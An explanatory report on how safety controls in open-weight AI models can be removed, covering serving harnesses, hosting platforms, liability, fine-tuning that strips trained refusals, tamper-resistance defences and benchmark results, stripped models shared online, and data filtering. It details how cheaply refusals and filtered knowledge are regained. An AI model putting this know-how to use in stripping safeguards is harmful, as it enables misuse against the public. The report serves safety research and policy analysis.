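# Safety controls in AI model weights, serving software and liability law: which can be removed, and by whom

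## What are the layers, and what counts as resisting removal?

A safeguard on an artificial intelligence (AI) model is any measure meant to stop the model from causing or assisting harm. Developers can train a safeguard into the model or run it in the software and online services around the model. If those safeguards fail or are missing, the law may still make someone pay for the damage. Different parties control these layers, and whoever controls a layer can usually weaken or remove it.

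Safety controls are hardest to maintain in open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and change. People can reach a closed-weight model only through its provider, so the provider keeps some control over how it behaves. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control on release. Open-weight models are widely used. Hall (2026), in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, cites a Mozilla count for August in which seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, were Chinese and open-weight.

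### Weights, training and fine-tuning

Weights are the learned numbers that determine how a model turns input into output. The larger of the two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI released for download in August 2025, has 116.8 billion of them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the file size as 60.8 gibibytes, small enough to fit on a cheap portable drive. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) defines a model as open if its weights are published, even if the developer publishes nothing else and restricts how the model may be used.

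During training, the developer's software gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next fragment with the actual one, and slightly adjusts the numbers that make up its weights in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Over trillions of fragments, the model learns facts, languages and programming. The run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on NVIDIA's H100 data-centre chips, or about 240 years on a single chip. This stage is called pretraining. In the next stage, post-training, the developer teaches the model to answer questions, use tools and decline certain requests.

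Developers can add safeguards at either stage. Data filtering removes selected dangerous material from the training data in the hope that the model never learns it. OpenAI, for example, filtered hazardous biosecurity text out of the pretraining data for gpt-oss. Refusal training comes later and teaches the model to decline harmful requests without removing what it knows, so a model that won't explain how to make a poison may still have the explanation in its weights.

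Fine-tuning is further training, usually brief, on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose. A hospital might fine-tune a model to draft discharge letters in its house style. Models are trained to refuse requests in much the same way, and fine-tuning can weaken a behavior as well as add one. Anyone who holds the weights can therefore attempt tampering, which means changing a model's weights or internal activity to weaken its safeguards. OpenAI acknowledges in the model card that determined attackers could fine-tune gpt-oss to bypass its refusals.

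### The harness, the platform and the law

Weights do nothing until a program loads them, passes text in and handles the output. That program and its settings make up the serving harness: the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's text), filters, tools, permissions, logs and a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment).

Engineers use the word "harness" in two senses. Most often they mean the software that lets a model act. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) gives the formula Agent = Model + Harness, where an agent is a system that works through a task by taking actions such as editing files or running code. De Macedo's *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) traces the word to the tack that ties a draught horse to its cart, and sets four conditions for an agent harness. The harness must run a loop in which the model reasons, acts and observes the result;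 give the model tools; manage what enters the model's working text; and include at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions.

Security researchers also use "harness" for the protective part. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) represents a harness as a pair, H = (P, C), where P is a set of security policies in ordinary language and C is a program that enforces decisions while the agent runs. The component that passes a command to the computer is also the natural place to block it, so the same code often does both jobs. This report therefore uses "harness" in both senses.

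The split between P and C matters for removal because an instruction in the system prompt never to delete files works only as far as the model follows it, while a file permission holds whatever the model writes. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a permission layer decides whether a tool call may run, a sandbox limits what the call can reach, and the model and everything it reads are outside the trusted part of the system. A classifier, a separate model that checks requests or answers and can block them, falls between P and C because it makes a statistical prediction, which ordinary code then acts on. Its weights are in a separate file, so a person who copies the main model can leave the classifier behind.

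The deployment platform is the service that distributes or runs a model and controls accounts and access to it. Examples are Hugging Face, which stores model files for others to download, and Amazon Bedrock, where customers pay to send requests to models on Amazon's machines. The platform controls who can use the model, whereas a filter in the harness checks what they ask. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, makes a similar division in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. It sorts safeguards into model-based, scaffolding-based and procedural ones, and the procedural ones include identity checks on customers and release in stages.

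Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. The duty depends on carelessness under negligence, but not under strict liability. Liability falls on people and companies, so it matters who did what. The developer trains a model, the modifier changes it, the host distributes it or runs it for others, the deployer builds it into a product, and the user uses it. With a closed model, one firm often fills most of these roles. Open weights "unbundle control", according to *Responsibility follows control* (Buytaert, 2026), which proposes dividing responsibility along the same lines.

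### One model in three places

Suppose a developer trains a model called Larch, teaches it to refuse requests for help with weapons, and builds a classifier that screens what users type. The developer also publishes the weights. One person uses Larch through the developer's website, another through a cloud company with no tie to the developer, and a third on a home computer.

| | The developer serves Larch | An unrelated cloud company serves Larch | A user runs a downloaded copy |
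|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights in use? | The developer | The cloud company | The user |
| Who runs the filters? | The developer | The cloud company, though its customer may be able to opt out | The user, if anyone |
| Who sees the logs? | The developer | The cloud company, and the customer for its own traffic | The user, if any logs exist |
| Who can switch the model off? | The developer, for everyone on its service | The cloud company, for its own customers | The user, for that one copy |

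A developer that runs a model on its own service can correct a mistake for all users at once. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, give the example of GPT-4o, a closed model that OpenAI updated in April 2025. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. A deployer that builds a product on such a service can add its own prompt, tools and records, but the developer's filters stay on the developer's machines.

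The cloud arrangement is common but easy to overlook, because "open-weight" suggests a file on somebody's own computer. In February 2026 Amazon's cloud business, AWS, added six open-weight models to Bedrock, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 (*Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models*, 2026). Amazon copies each developer's software into accounts that its own staff run. Developers cannot enter those accounts, so they cannot see the logs or customers' prompts and answers, according to AWS's *Data protection* page. Microsoft also does not share prompts and outputs with the developers of models it hosts this way. When Microsoft began hosting a version of DeepSeek's R1 model, it turned on its own content filter by default and let customers opt out. In the imaginary case, the cloud customer therefore gets Larch's refusals, which are built into the weights, but gets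 Larch's classifier only if the cloud company chooses to install it.

A developer that keeps its weights closed can negotiate more controls with the cloud companies that offer its model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is available on Bedrock only to customers who let Amazon keep their prompts and answers for up to 30 days and have its staff review them. AWS's *Data retention* page describes this review as Anthropic's condition, though Anthropic does not receive the content. If Anthropic had published the weights, a cloud company could have offered the model without the review, subject only to the licence terms.

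The host also controls when a model is shut off. AWS warns that requests to a model on Bedrock fail after its end-of-life date, unless the customer has a private arrangement with the developer. Only Amazon's dates apply there, even if they differ from the developer's, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* page. However, the cloud company that sells a model does not always run it. Anthropic operates the Claude models sold through Foundry, Microsoft's shop for AI models, on infrastructure that Anthropic manages. For the questions in the table, those customers are therefore closer to the first column than the second.

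People can run the smaller gpt-oss model at home, on a machine with as little as 16 gigabytes of memory. Developers often distribute open-weight models as bare files, so users have to add any filters, monitoring or access limits themselves, as Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in a joint paper summarised in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). A careful company may well add them, but a person who wants help with a weapon has no reason to. The developer can take down the download page, which slows the spread but leaves existing copies running. A thief who leaks a closed model's weights also takes them out of the developer's control. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) treats leaked and published weights alike, since the developer can decommission neither.

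### Five tests for a control

Removal means that a control stops operating. In evasion, by contrast, a user words a request so that the control lets it through, but the control keeps running for the next user. The same five questions apply to every layer: who can remove the control, what resources that takes, whether the control stays with a copy of the model, whether anyone can update or revoke it later, and whether anyone would notice that it had gone.

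Who can remove a control depends mostly on where it runs. Only the developer's staff or an intruder can disable a classifier on the developer's servers, but when the same classifier runs on a home computer, the user it is meant to restrain can disable it. A cloud customer is in between, and can remove the host's filter if the host has granted an opt-out.

The difficulty of removing a safeguard includes the money, computing time, skill and data required, as well as the damage removal does to the model. If removing a safeguard leaves a model that can no longer write a coherent paragraph, the safeguard has held. Tamper resistance is therefore how much effort it takes to defeat a safeguard while keeping the model useful. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make removal onerous. It is sensible to compare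 the effort of removal with the effort of training a comparable model. If the two are about equal, the safeguard has done about all that a safeguard in the weights could do. A safeguard that can be removed in an afternoon does very little, at least against anyone determined.

Unlike nearly all other controls, those in the weights travel with every copy of the model. Refusal training is copied with the file because it consists of the values of the numbers in it. A filter is copied only if someone includes it, and the recipient can still decline to run it. A modifier may also compress a model to fit a smaller machine or merge it with another, so the test of whether a control travels with a copy has to cover these modified versions as well as exact duplicates.

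A developer may need to update a model's safety controls because people find new ways to misuse it after release, or to revoke the model if releasing it was a mistake. Before the weights become public, the developer can change the filters, withdraw access, watch for misuse or shut the system down. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places the boundary at the point where users can download the weights. After that, the developer can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), developers cannot roll back all existing copies or ensure that each receives a safety update. A trained refusal therefore travels with the weights but cannot be changed by its developer after release, whereas the developer can quickly change a server's filter, which protects only that server.

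A developer will usually never find out whether someone has stripped the safeguards from a copy of its model on a private machine. A company that downloads a model has a different concern, which is whether someone upstream has altered it. Cryptographic signing helps here. The developer publishes a signature, and the company uses it to check that the file it received matches the original. Testing the model can't replace this check because, according to the Microsoft and NVIDIA paper, testing cannot establish what a file is, "only how it behaves". But because the recipient runs the check, signing protects only recipients who want the safeguards intact and does not stop those who plan to remove them.

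### Preventing an act and answering for it

Filters, permissions and refusals are all meant to stop an act before it is complete. Liability applies afterwards and addresses who should pay when models go awry, as Porcaro (2026) puts it in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*. If the person at home asks Larch for help with a weapon, no court intervenes before Larch answers. But fine-tuning cannot remove a legal duty, because the duty is not stored in the model's weights.

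The five tests still apply to liability, though the results are somewhat odd. A modifier cannot remove the duty by editing a model, but a legislature can abolish it, and a contract may shift the cost to another party. Each person who handles a copy of the model is liable, if at all, under the law that applies to that person, whereas a refusal travels with the copy. Legislators and judges can update the duty, but slowly. It also depends heavily on detection, since a victim has to discover the harm, trace it to a defendant and prove the link. McCabe reports in *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?* that courts have not yet fully tested how existing law applies to AI.

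Liability can prevent harm indirectly, because a developer that expects to be liable may test longer or decide against publishing the weights. This effect depends entirely on what people expect to lose, so it is weaker for a defendant who is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages a court would award, or who expects never to be found.

Some measures that look like technical controls work like legal ones. A licence that forbids harmful uses can come with every copy of the weights, but it doesn't prevent anyone from running the model. It only gives the developer grounds to act against a user who breaches it, if the developer can identify that user. Conversely, a statute can be preventive, even though a court enforces it, if it requires tests or safeguards before release. Closing an account both penalises misuse and hinders further requests, but it is only possible where users reach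 the model through a platform.

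## Do trained refusals survive once the weights are public?

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can retrain the model to remove its trained refusals. The evidence so far suggests that refusals rarely survive such deliberate retraining, even in models that researchers have hardened against it.

### Why the knowledge stays

Developers train a model to refuse by pairing harmful requests with polite refusals and adjusting the weights until a refusal is the most likely reply. This training does not penalise the model for keeping what it learned in pretraining. Developers also have good reason to leave most of that knowledge in place, since toxicologists need the same chemistry that a poisoner would use.

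The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* separates a model's latent capability (what it could do) from its disposition (what it tends to do when asked). Refusal training changes the disposition. The clearest sign that the capability survives is that very little retraining undoes the refusals. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) cites earlier work in which retraining on ten harmful examples was enough to make a model produce harmful answers. Ten examples cannot teach a model chemistry or programming, so what it then explains about those subjects must come from its earlier training.

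Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *TAMPERBENCH* that fine-tuning on harmless data made models more likely to answer harmful requests, with hardly any loss of ability. A likely reason is that the new training changes the same weights that produce the refusals. If a hospital fine-tunes a model on its discharge letters, for example, the letters contain no examples of refusing, so nothing in the training data helps preserve the refusals.

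### One move against many

The developer of an open-weight model has to finish its defence before release. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Few Steps Further* that the modifier acts afterwards, with access to the finished weights, and chooses the data, the training method and how long to train. The developer cannot solve this by training for longer, because the modifier can always choose a longer run. A failed attempt uses only some computing time, because the modifier still has the original file and can try again.

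A company that keeps its weights closed but sells fine-tuning as a service is much better placed to preserve refusals, because it can screen the customer's data, change how the training runs, or repair the model before handing it back. Hossain and colleagues note that the developer of a public model cannot enforce measures at those stages. That developer can rely only on defences built in before release.

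Such a defence therefore has to hold against more training than its designers tried. Zloczower and colleagues cite a rule of thumb from older research on machine-learning security that few realistic attackers can run 100 rounds of an attack but not 1,000. Yet researchers have usually tested these defences against one fixed amount of fine-tuning and reported the result at the end.

### How developers try to harden a model

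Someone who modifies a model to help with crime needs it to answer harmful requests and still do competent work. A defence can succeed by preventing either. Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen defences, twelve of them published since 2025. Twelve of the fifteen use what the survey calls anchoring, which aims to make harmful retraining ineffective. The other three use self-destruction, in which the retraining works but ruins the model.

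The defences look very different in detail, but their mathematics comes down to four templates. Each is a formula for a loss, a number that training pushes down. Write θ for all the model's weights together. L_safe(θ) is then low when the model refuses harmful requests, L_ability(θ) is low when it does well on ordinary tasks, and L_harm(θ) is low when it readily gives harmful answers. Every defence starts from the ordinary goal of a model that is both safe and useful:

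L_align(θ) = L_safe(θ) + L_ability(θ)

The first template, the robust-alignment basin, tries to keep the model safe when somebody nudges it:

max over δ in Δ of L_align(θ + δ), plus λ L_ability(θ)

Here δ is a small change to the weights or to the model's internal activity, and Δ is the set of changes the developer has decided to prepare for. Training with this formula teaches the model to behave well despite the worst change in Δ, and λ sets how much the second term counts. One defence of this kind, Vaccine, disturbs the model's internal activity while teaching it to refuse, which is meant to make the refusals withstand later disturbances. Such defences are vulnerable to a long enough retraining run, which can move the weights outside Δ.

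The second template removes harmful information:

L_align(θ) − β L_harm(θ) + α R_purge(θ)

Because of the minus sign, training now rewards the model for being bad at producing harmful answers. R_purge penalizes any useful structure in the model's internal activity when it processes harmful material, and α and β set the strength of the two terms. RepNoise, for example, pushes that activity towards random noise. If this works, harmful retraining has no usable features to build on.

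In the third template, the look-ahead defence, the developer attacks the model during training:

L_align(θ) + λ R(θ′), where θ′ = SimAttack(θ)

The developer simulates an attack on the current weights, producing altered weights θ′, and adds a penalty R if θ′ doesn't behave as the developer wants. TAR, probably the best-known defence against tampering, simulates several steps of harmful fine-tuning and penalises the original weights if those steps make progress. CTRAP uses the same formula to make the model self-destruct when someone tampers with it. It simulates a single harmful step and trains the model so that, after such a step, it answers ordinary conversation with a fixed error message.

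The last template, the coupling trap, does without a simulated attack and ties harmful improvement directly to general damage:

L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ)

SEAM makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general ability by changing how the gradients relate. A gradient shows which small change to the weights would alter a loss fastest, and fine-tuning uses it to reduce the loss step by step. SEAM trains the model so that the gradients for harmful and ordinary tasks oppose each other, and a step that lowers the loss on harmful tasks raises the loss on ordinary ones. SDD aims for a similar effect through its training data. It trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text, such as gardening advice in reply to a question about explosives. A modifier who trains away that habit should also damage the model's general ability to follow instructions.

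Each of the four formulas represents the modifier in a limited way, through a set of nudges, the features present at release, a short simulated attack or a trained link between two gradients. None of them keeps acting on the weights after release, so Zloczower and colleagues predicted that protection would fade as training continued.

### Seventy-two runs

To test this, they built six defences into each of four open-weight models: Llama-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Zephyr, all with seven or eight billion weights. Three of the defences were basins (Vaccine, VAA and SAM-unlearning), two were look-ahead defences (Booster and CTRAP), and one was a coupling trap (SDD). They then fine-tuned every defended model on harmful answers at three training speeds, for a total of 72 runs, each with three passes through the same data. For comparison, they fine-tuned the undefended models in the same way.

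At 21 points in each run, the researchers gave the model 1,000 harmful requests and scored its answers with StrongREJECT, an automated judge. Scores range from 0 to 1, low for a refusal and high for an answer that complies specifically and convincingly. A confident but wrong recipe could presumably score well, so the score measures lost refusals better than real danger. The researchers also gave each model 600 ordinary test questions to check whether it still performed well.

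In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The rise averaged 0.372 and ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, much as it did in the undefended models. Llama-2 with Vaccine, at the fastest training speed, went from 0.013 to 0.393, while its score on ordinary questions improved. The defences did worst on Llama-3.1 at that speed, where the six defended versions finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one finished at 0.528.

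One defence did hold, as Zephyr with VAA never scored above 0.069 at any speed. But it answered only 42.5% of the ordinary questions correctly even before any attack, compared with 66.4% for plain Zephyr. A developer using this defence would lose more than a third of the model's measured ability, and few would want to release such a model. Zloczower and colleagues also cannot rule out that a longer attack would have broken the defence.

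In some runs, the modification made the model less capable. When Qwen3 had VAA, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and fell back to 0.241, while the score on ordinary questions dropped from 45.5% to 25.5%, about what guessing yields with four options. That model is of little use, so the defence can be considered a partial success. CTRAP, which is meant to make the model collapse, was less effective on Zephyr, where harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 and the ordinary score fell only from 57.4% to 50.1%.

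The experiment was limited to one set of harmful data and a single random seed (the number that fixes the chance elements of training) per run. It did not test TAR, SEAM or any defence that removes harmful information. Zloczower and colleagues report an earlier study of TAR and RepNoise in which changes as small as a new random seed or a different training schedule overturned the original conclusions.

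### Would better versions hold?

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that the missing template does not guarantee tamper resistance. It might seem the most promising template because a model with no harmful information left should have nothing to recover. Rosati also led the work on RepNoise, so the criticism does not come from a rival.

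A developer would like to measure something about a released model that guarantees a modifier would need many training updates to make it perform a harmful task to a chosen standard. The candidate measure is mutual information, which is zero when the model's internal activity contains no information about the right answer. Rosati and colleagues constructed a model for which it is exactly zero, yet the model recovers the task after one update.

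This is possible because different weights can compute the same function but learn at different speeds. A toy model that multiplies its input by two weights gives identical outputs whether the weights are 1 and 6 or 2 and 3. But adding 0.1 to the first weight raises the product by 0.6 in one case and by 0.3 in the other. The two versions contain the same information, so any guarantee about τ based on information alone must also hold for the faster learner. The proof shows that purging cannot guarantee slow recovery, though it does not show that every purged model recovers quickly. The same reasoning extends to data filtering.

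Another approach is to simulate longer attacks. TAR generates a new simulated attack for every training step, which soon takes too much computation if the attacks are long. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* proposes PATCHER, which runs a long attack once, records the total change in the weights, and reuses that change for many steps of defensive training. In the paper's tests, after harmful fine-tuning, a model with PATCHER gave fully harmful answers to 18.2% of the requests in one benchmark, compared with 56.0% for a model with ordinary safety training and 91.2% for one with TAR.

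The designers ran these tests themselves, though, mainly on a model with only 1.5 billion weights, and most of the examples in the standard attack were harmless school mathematics. When the attack used harmful data from a different collection than the one PATCHER had trained against, the gap on that benchmark could shrink to 71.4% against 76.1%. The protection also weakened as the modifier's dataset grew, and simulating longer attacks brought diminishing gains. The modifier chooses the size and content of the dataset, so it looks as though they can still remove the refusals with more effort. Nobody outside the team appears to have tested PATCHER yet, so it is too early to dismiss it.

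### TamperBench

Zloczower and colleagues kept the attack fixed and varied only its length. TamperBench, a testing toolkit by Hossain and colleagues, instead searches for the attack that works best on each model. It covers nine kinds of tampering. Two are harmless fine-tuning of the sort a business might do, six retrain the model on harmful material in various forms, and one disturbs the model's internal activity while it runs, without changing the weights. For each combination of model and tampering, the software tried 40 configurations and kept the most harmful result.

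It kept that result only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, had fallen by no more than 10% from its level before tampering. Without this limit, the results could overstate how dangerous a tampered model is. One version of Qwen3 looked very harmful after unrestricted tampering, but its MMLU-Pro score had dropped from 59% to 18%, and a model that impaired may be unable to give much practical help with anything.

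The main comparison covered 21 models, five of them versions of Llama 3 with a published defence built in. The worst-case StrongREJECT score was above 0.74 for every one. Undefended models with seven or eight billion weights reached between 0.86 and 0.90. These scores are not comparable with those from the 72 runs, which used different requests and a weaker attack. Companies' ordinary post-training made no consistent difference. Qwen3 models were slightly more resistant with it than without it, and Llama 3 models were slightly less resistant.

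TAR lowered the worst case by 0.12, the best result among the defended models. But it had already cut the model's MMLU-Pro score from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any tampering. Some of that drop came from misformatted answers, and most came from incorrect answers. The 10% cap is measured from each model's own starting score, so someone who removes the safeguards from this version still ends up with a poor model.

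Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences themselves and added each to three models. With four of the seven (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD), average harmfulness under malicious tampering stayed within 0.04 of the undefended level on the two models that had been through post-training. Two others severely reduced the Llama models' general ability, but the models were still harmful after tampering.

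Most of the models in TamperBench are small, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, far fewer than the larger gpt-oss model has. Early runs on two bigger models give no sign that size helps a model resist tampering. Under one kind of harmful fine-tuning, Llama 3 reached 0.93 with 70 billion weights and 0.83 with 8 billion, while Qwen3 reached 0.86 with 32 billion weights, compared with 0.81 for a smaller version. Two models are too few for a firm conclusion, and TamperBench did not test the largest open-weight models.

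### What defenders claim and what outsiders find

Casper and colleagues found the same pattern in the wider literature. Researchers who propose a defence often report that it resists thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other teams test the defences, even the best resist only several hundred steps of harmful fine-tuning. Many methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge fail within dozens of steps. Those that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, as TAR did in TamperBench.

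The gap between the two sets of figures looks wider than it is because one counts steps and the other counts examples. A step is one adjustment of the weights, usually based on several examples. If each step uses eight, 300 steps use 2,400 examples, so a claim of resistance to a couple of thousand examples could be true. The claims of resistance to tens of thousands still have no outside support.

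Even the higher figures might not matter much. Casper and colleagues point out that several thousand steps of fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a comparable model. Collecting suitable harmful data may be a bigger obstacle for someone modifying the model, though Casper and colleagues consider its size unclear.

### Stripped models in circulation

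Most people who want a model without refusals don't have to retrain one, because others have already done so and shared the results. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (NPR, via WXXI News, May 2026) reports that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models stripped of refusals by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. In *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (Financial Times, via The Irish Times, May 2026), the maker of one removal tool claims that people have used it to produce more than 3,500 stripped models, with 13 million downloads. The Financial Times' journalists stripped one of Meta's Llama models in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. Google responded that the technique is a known challenge for all open models.

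Other counts differ because they cover different things. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports more than 6,500 models whose labels advertised missing safeguards as of July 2026. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) used a much wider search and an AI classifier, and found 12,360 repositories connected with removing safeguards. Only 3,471 of them held original models stripped of safeguards. Another 8,164 held compressed copies, which run on cheaper machines, and the rest held merged models and harmful datasets. An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), identified 11,598 stripped models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face. These differences mean the counts can't be read as a trend. NPR's comparison with 2024 is better evidence of growth, though it covers only one method.

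None of the counts measures harm, because one person can download a model many times and some users have legitimate purposes. WXXI News mentions cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks, alongside anecdotes about an Islamic State supporter and a would-be phone scammer. Since the models run privately, nobody can say what share of their use is harmful.

Sharing changes what tamper resistance has to achieve. Laboratory tests measure the effort that one modifier needs, but one modifier's work can serve everyone who downloads the result. The removal tool's maker told the Financial Times that he had removed the refusals from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. A defence that made the job a hundred times slower would have held him up for about six days, after which the modified copy would have been as easy to download as any other. Such a delay helps only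 if it is long compared with the model's useful life.

### What a weak safeguard still does

Defenders of refusal training can argue that it is worth having even if an expert can remove it, because most users never modify a model. This argument has some merit. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) found that unmodified open-weight models complied with an average of 19.2% of unsafe requests, while modified models complied far more often. Someone who asks for help with a crime on impulse, using whatever model is already installed, will probably be refused. Refusal training offers less protection against someone willing to spend a few minutes searching for a copy with the refusals removed. Kawin Ethayarajh, a researcher at the University of Chicago, told the Financial Times that removal once took an informed and persistent person but is now much easier for an average one.

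Weak safeguards are easier to justify when refusals are lost by accident. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its letters wants to keep the refusals, and it isn't searching for the settings that do the most damage. In TamperBench, the undefended Llama 3 model had an average harmfulness of 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.26 with the CRL defence. Hossain and colleagues also tried a much weaker attack, a short run in which only a small share of the examples were harmful, as might happen if some bad material slipped into a company's data. After they tuned the Booster defence for this situation, it cut harmfulness on Qwen3 from 0.56 to 0.07. On one Llama 3 model it cut harmfulness only from 0.56 to 0.41, and against the full-strength attack every version of Booster still ended at 0.82 or higher.

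This protection can reduce a model's capability. Even the tuned version of Booster lowered one Llama 3 model's MMLU-Pro score by 0.08, from about 0.45. The hospital may have a better option because it controls its own fine-tuning. It can mix examples of refusals into its data, test the model afterwards and repair any damage. The developer of a public model cannot intervene at those later stages, but any modifier who wants the refusals to survive can.

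## Can dangerous knowledge be kept out of the weights?

The defences in the previous section all start with a model that has already learned the harmful material. Data filtering leaves that material out of the training data, so the weights never store it. In most tests, filtering takes more retraining to undo than safeguards added after pretraining, sometimes far more. But the retraining still takes little compute, and filtering doesn't stop a model from using harmful information that a user supplies later.

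### Absent and suppressed knowledge

Refusal training suppresses dangerous knowledge but leaves it in the weights, so someone modifying the model only has to undo that training. If the knowledge is absent, they need documents that contain it and enough training for the model to learn from them. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, so that is the natural stage at which to keep dangerous knowledge out.

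Some researchers have instead tried to remove knowledge from a finished model, which they call unlearning. In practice these methods mostly suppress it too, as an experiment in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) shows. The researchers fine-tuned two kinds of model on Wikipedia text unrelated to hazardous biology. The first kind had seen hazardous biology in pretraining and then received circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when it handles harmful topics. It soon began answering hazardous biology questions again. The second kind had never seen the material, and its score on those questions did not change. The Wikipedia text could not have taught either model the answers, so the first must have still had them after circuit breaking.

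Filtering seems to work for facts but not for conduct. When other teams filtered toxic text out of pretraining data, their models were sometimes less resistant to certain attacks than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference arises because precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents, whereas a model can learn rudeness, or a willingness to help with anything, from almost any text. Filtering is a poor substitute for refusal training, so a developer would normally want both.

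### The Deep Ignorance models

The *Deep Ignorance* team came from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models. They began with 24,453 scientific papers that experts had labelled as a stand-in for hazardous biology, and used a language model to list about 6,000 terms typical of those papers. Software then searched more than 400 million documents and cleared any that contained fewer than two of the terms. This step cleared about nine in ten documents and took very little computing power, because looking up words doesn't require an AI model.

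A small classifier could then read the remaining documents and decide which ones to remove. It used an estimated 0.83% of the computation that went into training the model. The team's strong filter skipped the classifier and removed everything the word list flagged, about 8% of the pretraining documents. Their weak filter did the same for most of the training but used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 5% of documents instead of 9%. Filters this cautious discard a lot of harmless text. According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), when the team's filter was set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

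The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). The models had the same design and the same amount of training text, so any difference between them should come from the filtering. They are weak by current standards because the team stopped adding training once the unfiltered model could answer half the questions in the main test.

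That test, WMDP-Bio, has about 1,200 multiple-choice questions on biology and laboratory technique. The answers are fairly harmless but overlap with what a bioweapons project would need to know. Someone who always picks the longest of the four answers scores 46%, so the researchers dropped every question that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. In a second version, they hid the options and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer. The filtered models scored somewhat above chance on the shortened multiple-choice test and at about chance on the version with hidden options.

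Filtering had little effect on general ability. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of common sense, reading and academic knowledge. However, EleutherAI's blog post, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, mentions a slight drop on one academic test with the strong filter.

The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the flagged papers for up to 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens. This was a demanding test because the WMDP-Bio questions came from the same body of research. The filtered models improved but still scored below the unfiltered model, while the models with circuit breaking matched it after a little retraining. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that filtering resisted tampering more than ten times as well as the best defences added after pretraining.

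300 million tokens, though, is only about 0.06% of the models' training data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such run costs about $50 in computing time and conclude that less than $100 would reverse the safeguard. That conclusion goes further than the original results, since the filtered models had not fully caught up when the runs ended, but the cost is so low that the exact figure hardly matters.

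O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be a bigger obstacle to retraining than computing power. The WMDP papers and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and documents with real weapons value should be harder to find and check. The difficulty of getting data could well stop a lone amateur, but it would be less of an obstacle for a group that already employs biologists. If such a group published its retrained model, the amateur could download it.

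Researchers also dispute what caused the resistance. Rosati and colleagues, whose argument about learning speeds appears in the previous section, ran a short test on the published Deep Ignorance models. After a preparatory change that took little compute and left its answers as they were, the filtered model learned the retraining questions about as well as the unfiltered one. Their conclusion that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance of its own seems too strong, because the filtered model still scored lower on questions kept out of the retraining (54%, compared with 60%), although with only three runs of each model the gap could be chance. The result does show that a modifier who prepares well may need much less retraining than the original tests suggest.

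### When the model can look it up

A model that lacks a fact can still use it if somebody puts it in the prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues took the abstracts of 1,000 papers on hazardous biology and had a language model write a question about each. The filtered and unfiltered models answered each question twice, once without the abstract and once with it in the prompt. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstract, but with it they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model.

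The test gave the models the exact passage they needed, which made the task easier than if they had to find it themselves. But many models now work with search tools, and a user who runs a downloaded copy can connect it to any search engine or private library. Filtering removed the models' memory of particular facts but left their general ability to read a scientific text and draw conclusions from it.

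How much this matters depends on what the person could do alone. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find the information, the person could use the tool without the model, so the model adds little. This argument is persuasive for a single fact but less so for a long project, in which a model might read hundreds of papers, explain them to a beginner and work out why an experiment failed. A multiple-choice test about one abstract can't measure that kind of help.

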